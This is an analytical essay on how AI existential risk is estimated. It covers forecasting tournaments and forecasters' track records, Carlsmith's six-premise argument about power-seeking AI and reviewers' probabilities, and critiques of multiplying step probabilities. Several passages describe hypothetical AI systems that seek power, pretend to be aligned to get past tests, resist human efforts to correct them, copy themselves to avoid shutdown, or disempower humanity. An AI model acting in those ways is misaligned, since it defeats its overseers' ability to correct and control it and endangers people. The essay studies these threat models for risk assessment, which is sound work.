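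Differences in definition do not fully explain the gap between the estimates. The panel's 16 per cent covers any AI-driven event, and 50 deaths are enough to qualify, so it should be higher than the figure for any single Delphi risk, but four of the five risks in the table are above it. One reason may be that the Delphi scale includes gradual harms, such as rising inequality or the erosion of democracy, that do not occur as single events. Another is that the Delphi study reports means and the panel reports medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean for extinction or disempowerment was three times the median.

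The choice of people probably matters too. Delphi participants could nominate themselves, and each rated the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not trained forecasters and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Asking one group both sets of questions would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the wording and how much from the choice of experts.

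## How accurate the forecasters have been

Experts and superforecasters argued for four months without settling which group is closer to the truth about the risk of human extinction from AI. Comparing their records on questions that already have answers could help choose between them, but only if skill at those questions carries over to forecasting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute was first able to look for such a link in 2025, when some predictions from its 2022 tournament came due.

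### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score averages the squared distance between forecast and outcome over all of a forecaster's questions, so lower is better. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The tournament's superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and its experts 8.6 per cent. On this one question their Brier scores would be

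superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84.

A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. A single bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but over hundreds of questions luck averages out and the scores reflect skill. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

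An extinction forecast can receive such a score only if humanity survives. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent will score 0.00001 and the AI experts' 3 per cent will score 0.0009. Both scores are excellent, and the difference between them is tiny. After more than seventy years, someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should give the lower one a probability of only 50.7 per cent. Any useful evidence about these forecasts therefore has to be indirect.

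### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

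Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, though, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule would also predict that AI never causes a catastrophe, and it would keep scoring well until one happened.

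Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on the Olympiad question and on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
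| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

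On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results followed from the same fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are little stronger as evidence than a single ratio of two to four. Someone who began evenly split on whose view of AI progress to trust should therefore end up 67 to 80 per cent in favour of the experts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, and the figure would be 98 per cent.

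We can learn little about extinction risk from these results. The Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Some of the accurate forecasters were worried about long-term risk and others were not. Errors about the speed of AI progress also explain only part of the disagreement between the two groups, because their extinction estimates stayed far apart even when the organisers told them to assume that labour-replacing AI would arrive by 2070. The rest of the disagreement is about what such AI would do, which none of the resolved questions tested.

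The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Later forecasts have mostly repeated the error. In August and September 2025, the Institute's standing expert panel, LEAP, gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 20 per cent chance by 2030 (*Wave 2*, 2025). These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

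The panel's written reasons show how careful people went wrong. Many panelists with low estimates started from a base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which made a 2027 award almost impossible whatever AI could do. Because that second reason concerns the prize rules, some of the low estimates reflect the panelists' views of AI less than they seem to.

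*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects more forecasts that proved wrong, including some of Todd's own. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI systems reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

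Forecasters have also predicted METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 80 per cent of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

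Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far.

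People who expected very fast progress have erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, and later revised that figure to about 75 per cent.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two ways to read this record. The errors may be one mistake counted many times, since AI abilities tend to advance together, and even a good forecaster's 95 per cent predictions fail one time in twenty. Or AI may be a field where the superforecasters' usual method, a base rate with small adjustments, works worse than reasoning from a large idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data. The second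 reading has become more plausible as the misses have continued for four years. It weakens the case for low extinction estimates based on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. It does less to support high estimates, because scaling laws are trends in measured data and there is no such trend for extinction.

### Small probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated events. The chance that none happens is 37 per cent if the forecaster is exactly right and 90 per cent if the true figure is 1 in 1,000, so seeing none happen is only weak evidence that the forecast was too high. It would take about 300 such events, none of which happened, before 1 per cent started to look doubtful. The tournament had 38 resolved questions of all kinds, far fewer than this test needs.

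Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare two imaginary forecasters. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same, except that G says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of a better Brier score than G. With the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, F would need about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

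That conclusion is too strong. In their set-up F and G forecast different events, so most of the noise comes from one of them having easier questions or better luck. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and the rest of the noise cancels. For a floor of ε, F's average advantage per question is ε³/3 and the variance of that advantage is about ε⁴/3. The number of questions needed is then roughly

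2.7 × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000 for ε = 0.01,

where 2.7 is the factor for 95 per cent confidence. Only about 800 of those questions would concern events below 1 per cent. A tournament made up of rare events could therefore expose people who inflate small risks, although it would not show that their habits on ordinary rare events carry over to extinction.

The way a question asks for a probability can affect the answer more than the forecaster's skill does. When the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about extinction, they first answered in percentages, and their median probability of extinction from AI was 2 per cent. It fell to 1 in 30 million in a follow-up that showed people a list of known odds and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

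The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so its results don't show which mattered more. The median for extinction from any cause also fell, from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million. The lower figure is inconsistent with Ord's estimate of about 1 in a million for asteroids and comets alone, because extinction from all causes can't be less likely than extinction from one of them. There is no comparable check on the 5 per cent figure.

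### A panel question that people misread

Better wording does not always solve the problem, because wording that makes a question easier to score can make it harder to understand. In November 2025 the Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had instead asked what percentage of the panel's members would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the best match for events.

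The two can differ a good deal. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 10 per cent chance, and expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it by mistake if it does not. The expected share is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%.

The correct answer to the panel's question is 17 per cent, but this expert's probability of rapid progress is 10.

The writer Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and other critics worked out its consequences. The Institute then changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that votes can be counted in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. But at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear how many answers are forecasts of votes and how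 many are personal probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so someone who expected less than that had no scenario to choose. The panel's 2026 estimates of catastrophe do not depend on this question, because panellists made them by assuming each scenario in turn.

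### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic, and that all of them fail for AI extinction. Inductive estimates come from past cases, as car insurers' do. The proposed comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, give no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deductive estimates come from a trusted model. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because the frequency of impacts falls predictably with size and nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust an impact would raise. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no one has a comparable model of either.

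The remaining method is subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that the forecaster need not explain. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 ranging from 0.25 to 12 per cent, a factor of nearly 50. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rewarding people for predicting one another's answers does not help, because later participants can now copy the tournament's published medians. They conclude that a government cannot justify costly restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, with estimates that reasonable people can reject.

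Shendruk (2026) puts the objection more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and saying that combining such hunches only produces another. Khlaaf told Scripps News that falsifiability keeps scientific claims from resembling religious ones. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told the outlet that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

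Every decision contains an implicit forecast, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) puts it, but that doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction, at a cost that a government considers as bad as a million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, halving a risk p saves p × 4.15 billion lives in expectation, so the measure is worthwhile if p is above 0.024 per cent. A government that refuses it is behaving as if the risk were lower than that. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' 3 per cent are both above the threshold, so here their disagreement does not matter. If the cost were as bad as 50 million deaths, the threshold would be 1.2 per cent. The two estimates would then support opposite decisions, and nothing in the groups' records shows which to follow.

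The second reply is that forecasters can be tested on events that come before the final outcome. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful even for unique or rare events, partly because they show who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, provided that the milestone is clearly defined and matters outside a test. The results since 2022 support forecasting such milestones, because they revealed an error forecasters shared about the speed of AI progress, which vaguer statements would have hidden. But forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their extinction estimates, so the results don't support using accuracy on milestones to decide whose extinction estimates to trust.

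This reply also answers part of Khlaaf's complaint. A personal probability can inform a decision without being a scientific hypothesis, but the underlying claims about AI capabilities should be testable. For example, Xing doubts that an AI system could make a deadly virus, because the work depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and laboratory trials can test that. We can also test the forecast that METR or a similar group will find, by 2030, an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

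The third reply is that disregarding an estimate is also a policy choice. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make the danger worse. They respond that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but a weak one against measures that impose little burden, such as testing models or reporting incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked only that the policies also help if it is high. The commenter is right on this point, because the unreliability of the estimates is not evidence that the risk is small.

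Another commenter argued that governments need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and that a more accurate p(doom) would not show this. For an asteroid, analysts can first estimate the danger if nobody acts, then the effect of trying to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them, and a forecast of doom has to assume something about how far they will succeed. A minister cannot tell from a 5 per cent estimate alone whether the forecaster expects a great deal of safety work or very little.

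## Estimates built from a chain of steps

One way to bring out the assumptions behind a forecast of doom is to split the catastrophe into steps that must all happen, estimate each step given the earlier ones, and multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company builds a dangerous system, a 40 per cent chance that such a system escapes control, and a 10 per cent chance that an escape is permanent. The chance of a permanent escape is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. The multiplication is exact, so any error comes from the probabilities people choose or from routes to the same outcome that skip a step.

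### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known estimate of this kind while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that model the world well enough to work out how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The worry is that they might seek power because it helps with almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Unlike nuclear contamination, an APS system with the wrong objectives might resist people's efforts to deal with it.

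| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
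| This scales until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65 per cent for feasibility is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for, and he invites readers to substitute their own. The 80 per cent for incentives reflects his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will be necessary or very useful for many tasks, or will emerge anyway as developers make systems more sophisticated. The other 20 per cent covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.

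The alignment premise is harder to judge because it compares two difficulties. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very hard, since developers select systems for measurable behaviour and neither control nor understand their objectives directly. But a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, and he thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, and regulation, liability and public backlash to make companies wary of releasing doubtful systems. A system that pretended to be aligned could get past the tests, though he is unsure how common such deception would be.

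If the alignment premise holds, developers are probably building dangerous systems that look tempting to deploy. Carlsmith therefore puts the probability of damage above $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, at 65 per cent. He expects the less responsible developers to deploy such systems first and others to follow for fear of falling behind. Warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alarm people in time to act, lower his estimate, as do limits on what the systems can do and the strong incentives to avoid such expensive mistakes.

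Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent probability that, if the earlier premises hold, the harm would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. AI systems might gain power by hacking, earning money, renting computers, persuading people or taking over automated factories. But manufacturing needs infrastructure that is hard to hide, and a system that beats the best individual may still lose to organised groups with AI of their own. People might also respond to disasters with recalls, laws and bans, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power. Very fast AI progress would leave less time for that response. Carlsmith gives 95 per cent to the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he has not thought about it much. He leaves some doubt because the AI systems in charge might make something good of the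 future.

Carlsmith treats 5 per cent as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not satisfy every premise. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time. Using low values for all the premises gave a total of about 1 per cent, and using high values gave about 40 per cent. He also notes, as general reasons for doubt, that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

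In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. Even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, the product would rise only to 0.051 / 0.65, or 7.9 per cent, so faster AI progress probably does not fully explain the change.

### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for rough figures and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of the reviews, by philosophers, AI researchers and others, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In 2023 he added the answers of 21 superforecasters whom the forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited. The table orders everyone by overall estimate, which need not be the product of the other six figures.

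| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
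| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
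| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, and the median of the twelve reviewers' estimates is about 3 per cent, close to Carlsmith's own. The extremely low estimates result mostly from two premises. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems would tend to seek power and that any disempowerment would be permanent, so he gives 0.1 per cent to the alignment premise and 0.5 per cent to the disempowerment premise. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both, his total would be 0.7 per cent, about 32,000 times his actual estimate. The anonymous computer scientist may have misread the final premise.

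No single premise explains the disagreement among the other reviewers. Multiplying Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures gives 44 per cent, about 107 times the result from Ben Garfinkel's. Kokotajlo's figure is 5 times Garfinkel's for alignment, 3.2 times for disempowerment, 2.6 times for feasibility and 1.8 times for damage. Incentives and the final premise add little to the gap. Kokotajlo's figures are higher because he expects advanced AI by about 2030 and doubts that society would respond well to warning shots, while Garfinkel thinks developers may find it easy to select for systems that do not seek power.

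People with similar totals can also disagree about the individual steps. David Wallace's total is only 2 per cent mainly because he gives a 10 per cent chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. If they were certain to be feasible by then, his other figures would imply a total of about 17 per cent. Garfinkel's would imply only 1.4 per cent, because he also doubts that such systems would be dangerous. Evidence of rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than Garfinkel's, but a survey that recorded only their totals would not show this difference.

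The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much more optimistic about the second. Their medians for the steps multiply to 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their median overall answer, an example of the problem with multiplying medians that Beard and colleagues described. On separate questions they gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The later deadline makes the 6 per cent hard to compare with the chain, but the same people can sound more worried when the question is not broken into parts.

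### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the whole method is unsound. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, illustrates his objection with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives 1.6 per cent, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2 per cent. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

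A low forecast in August could still have been reasonable. The mistake was assuming that Trump's chances at the remaining steps would be no better after four surprising successes than before. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology", and his objections apply directly to Carlsmith's argument.

People find it hard to imagine how much they would learn if the early steps came true. Suppose that governments and companies are either careless or careful about AI, with equal probability, and that a catastrophe needs three failures. Each failure has a 90 per cent chance in the careless world and a 10 per cent chance in the careful one. At the outset each failure looks 50 per cent likely, and 0.5³ is 12.5 per cent. The right answer is the average over the two worlds:

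(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, and the world is equally likely to be careless, with a 90 per cent chance of each failure, or careful, with a 10 per cent chance. The first failure then has a 50 per cent chance. If it happens, it is strong evidence that the world is careless, so the second should get 82 per cent and, if that happens too, the third should get 89 per cent. The chance of all three is about 36.5 per cent. A forecaster who gives each failure 50 per cent treats them as independent and gets 12.5 per cent, about a third of the correct figure.

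People also avoid extreme probabilities. Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps a probability near 50 per cent will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. Soares's own estimates show a milder version of the effect, falling from 77 per cent with a three-premise version of the argument to 69 per cent when he estimated all six premises off the cuff.

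Carlsmith included the shorter version as a check, and his own figures of 65, 35 and 20 per cent also multiply to about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and admits he had grown used to thinking in six steps.

Finally, a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain stops wherever alignment turns out not to be much harder. That happens with a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 31.2 per cent. Suppose that in a tenth of those futures careless developers release power-seeking systems anyway, and that the later premises keep their probabilities. The second route then adds

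0.312 × 0.1 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.8 percentage points,

and the total rises from 5.1 to 5.9 per cent. If it happens in half of those futures, the addition is 3.9 points and the total is 9 per cent. The two routes can simply be added because they cannot both occur.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence until people have lost control. This could happen without power-seeking ever causing $1 trillion of damage. If it had a 5 per cent chance, and were independent of a catastrophe that a chain of steps put at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one of the two would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. Carlsmith told Soares that he doubted missing routes made up anything close to half the risk from power-seeking AI, but his estimate does not cover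 a gradual handover in which no system seeks power.

Listing routes to catastrophe can instead make the estimate too high. Someone who names ten independent routes and gives each a 5 per cent probability will arrive at 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into steps. Soares sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the probability of survival is 22.5 per cent.

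Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. If survival were certain with all three and had a 40 per cent chance otherwise, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or 53.5 per cent. Both arguments therefore depend on the probability of reaching the same outcome outside the chain, which is the number such arguments are least likely to include.

### In defence of splitting

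A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced Carlsmith's report, objected that a 5 per cent estimate means being 95 per cent confident of no such disaster, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. In his exchange with Soares, he gave the example of someone who will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Forecasters should split up a prediction like that. They need to identify the steps an outcome actually requires and treat any common cause, such as general incompetence, as a separate step.

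Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method from experience. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of later revival, as an egregious case. Kaufman answers that his probabilities were conditional and that he wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add unnecessary steps. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the early steps as already true, and that in his first attempt the chance of failure for "other reasons" had crept up to 75 per cent. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rate at each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate. Those businesses can observe each rate, which nobody can do for AI takeover, so his defence supports the habit of breaking a problem into steps more than it supports any particular estimate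 made that way.

Splitting an estimate into steps can be useful even when the product is unreliable, as the argument between Soares and Carlsmith shows. They disagreed about whether an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. Soares thought the range of ability between the two was so narrow that developers would probably pass straight through it, and Carlsmith said he was considering a higher estimate for disempowerment as a result.

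They also disagreed about warning shots. Soares expected no worldwide end to research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after the coronavirus pandemic had cost $10 trillion. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after far smaller accidents, and thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans. Soares's final figure was 77 per cent and Carlsmith's was 5 per cent, but history and future incidents can inform these narrower questions.

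Splitting an estimate into steps works less well when people define the steps differently. Soares replaced APS systems with his own idea of a dangerous system, so part of the gap between his figures and Carlsmith's may come from the definitions.

### Fault trees for superintelligence

A fault tree can show several routes at once. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, so their conditional probabilities multiply. An OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough, like the sudden and gradual routes above.

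Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, or builds improved successors, until it is far more intelligent than people. Catastrophe requires six conditions, all under AND gates:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds the initial system, or "seed AI";
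- containment fails, so the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world;
- people fail to give it safe goals;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

They added influence diagrams, which show how a decision changes the chance of an event. The decisions include review boards for risky research, funding for safety research, building restrictions into an AI system, and using some AI systems to restrain others. They attached each decision to the part of the tree it might affect, so a government can see whether a measure is meant to prevent the system, contain it or make its goals safe.

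Barrett and Baum did not estimate the probability of catastrophe. They judged many of the inputs highly uncertain and said that quantifying them rigorously would take substantial research beyond the paper. A probability calculated from their tree would also measure something different from Carlsmith's estimate, since they assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave a 95 per cent probability that it is one, at least when people are permanently disempowered against their will.

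The type of gate affects how much a safety measure reduces the risk, even when no numbers have been assigned. Under an AND gate, halving the probability of any one condition halves the total, provided the other conditional probabilities stay the same. Under an OR gate with two independent routes of 5 per cent each, halving the probability of one route reduces the total only from 9.75 to 7.4 per cent. A chain that omits some routes therefore understates the total risk and overstates the share of it that a single measure can remove.

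The trees do not solve the multiple-stage problem, because six conditions at 50 per cent each still multiply to 1 in 64. Loss of control also differs from the failures engineers usually study, such as a reactor's backup pump breaking down, because an AI system seeking power might look for weaknesses in all its restraints at once. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites researchers who argue that classic component-failure and probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems that include AI. Some of them favour STPA, a method that looks for unsafe interactions between a system and whatever controls it, and others favour new forms of probabilistic assessment. STPA can find hazards that an analysis of component failures would miss, but it does not estimate their probabilities.

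### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to represent the whole debate about AI risk instead of one argument. It started from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements in that debate. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes how the team used a literature review and conversations with experts to extend the diagram into a model of the key hypotheses and the links between them. The first software version could accept probability estimates, but the model did not yet estimate the risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the series of posts that introduced the work, describes the model as preliminary and lists exploration, planning and decision support as possible uses.

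A follow-up, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, moved to a quantitative model. Experts on AI risk disagree to a degree that would be unusual in other fields. Two meteorologists, for example, seldom give 15 and 80 per cent for the same rain. The model therefore has one layer for uncertainty about what will happen and another for variation between experts. It produces a spread of probabilities rather than a single figure, and that spread is only as good as the opinions that go into it.

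In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to avoid building such models by hand. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, uses AI to extract a probabilistic model from a written argument. Its main test case is Carlsmith's report, chosen because each premise comes with a number, a reason and a clear dependence on the earlier ones, as the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* explains. The conversion lets a reader change one premise and see the effect on the rest, but it adds no evidence about whether 40 per cent was the right figure for alignment. Most writing on AI risk is also far less orderly than Carlsmith's.

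### Decomposed estimates since 2025

People still estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog split the case for doom into five stages and estimated a low risk. Critics called this an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, although five stages do not have to produce a small number. If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, the total risk is 59 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 33 per cent.

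*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, led to a more useful dispute about one stage. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had estimated a 70 per cent chance that training on human feedback would align the large majority of AI systems capable of seizing power, well enough to remove the existential threat. A commenter defended the figure, arguing that the best current versions of such training might well work and that critics should address those rather than older ones.

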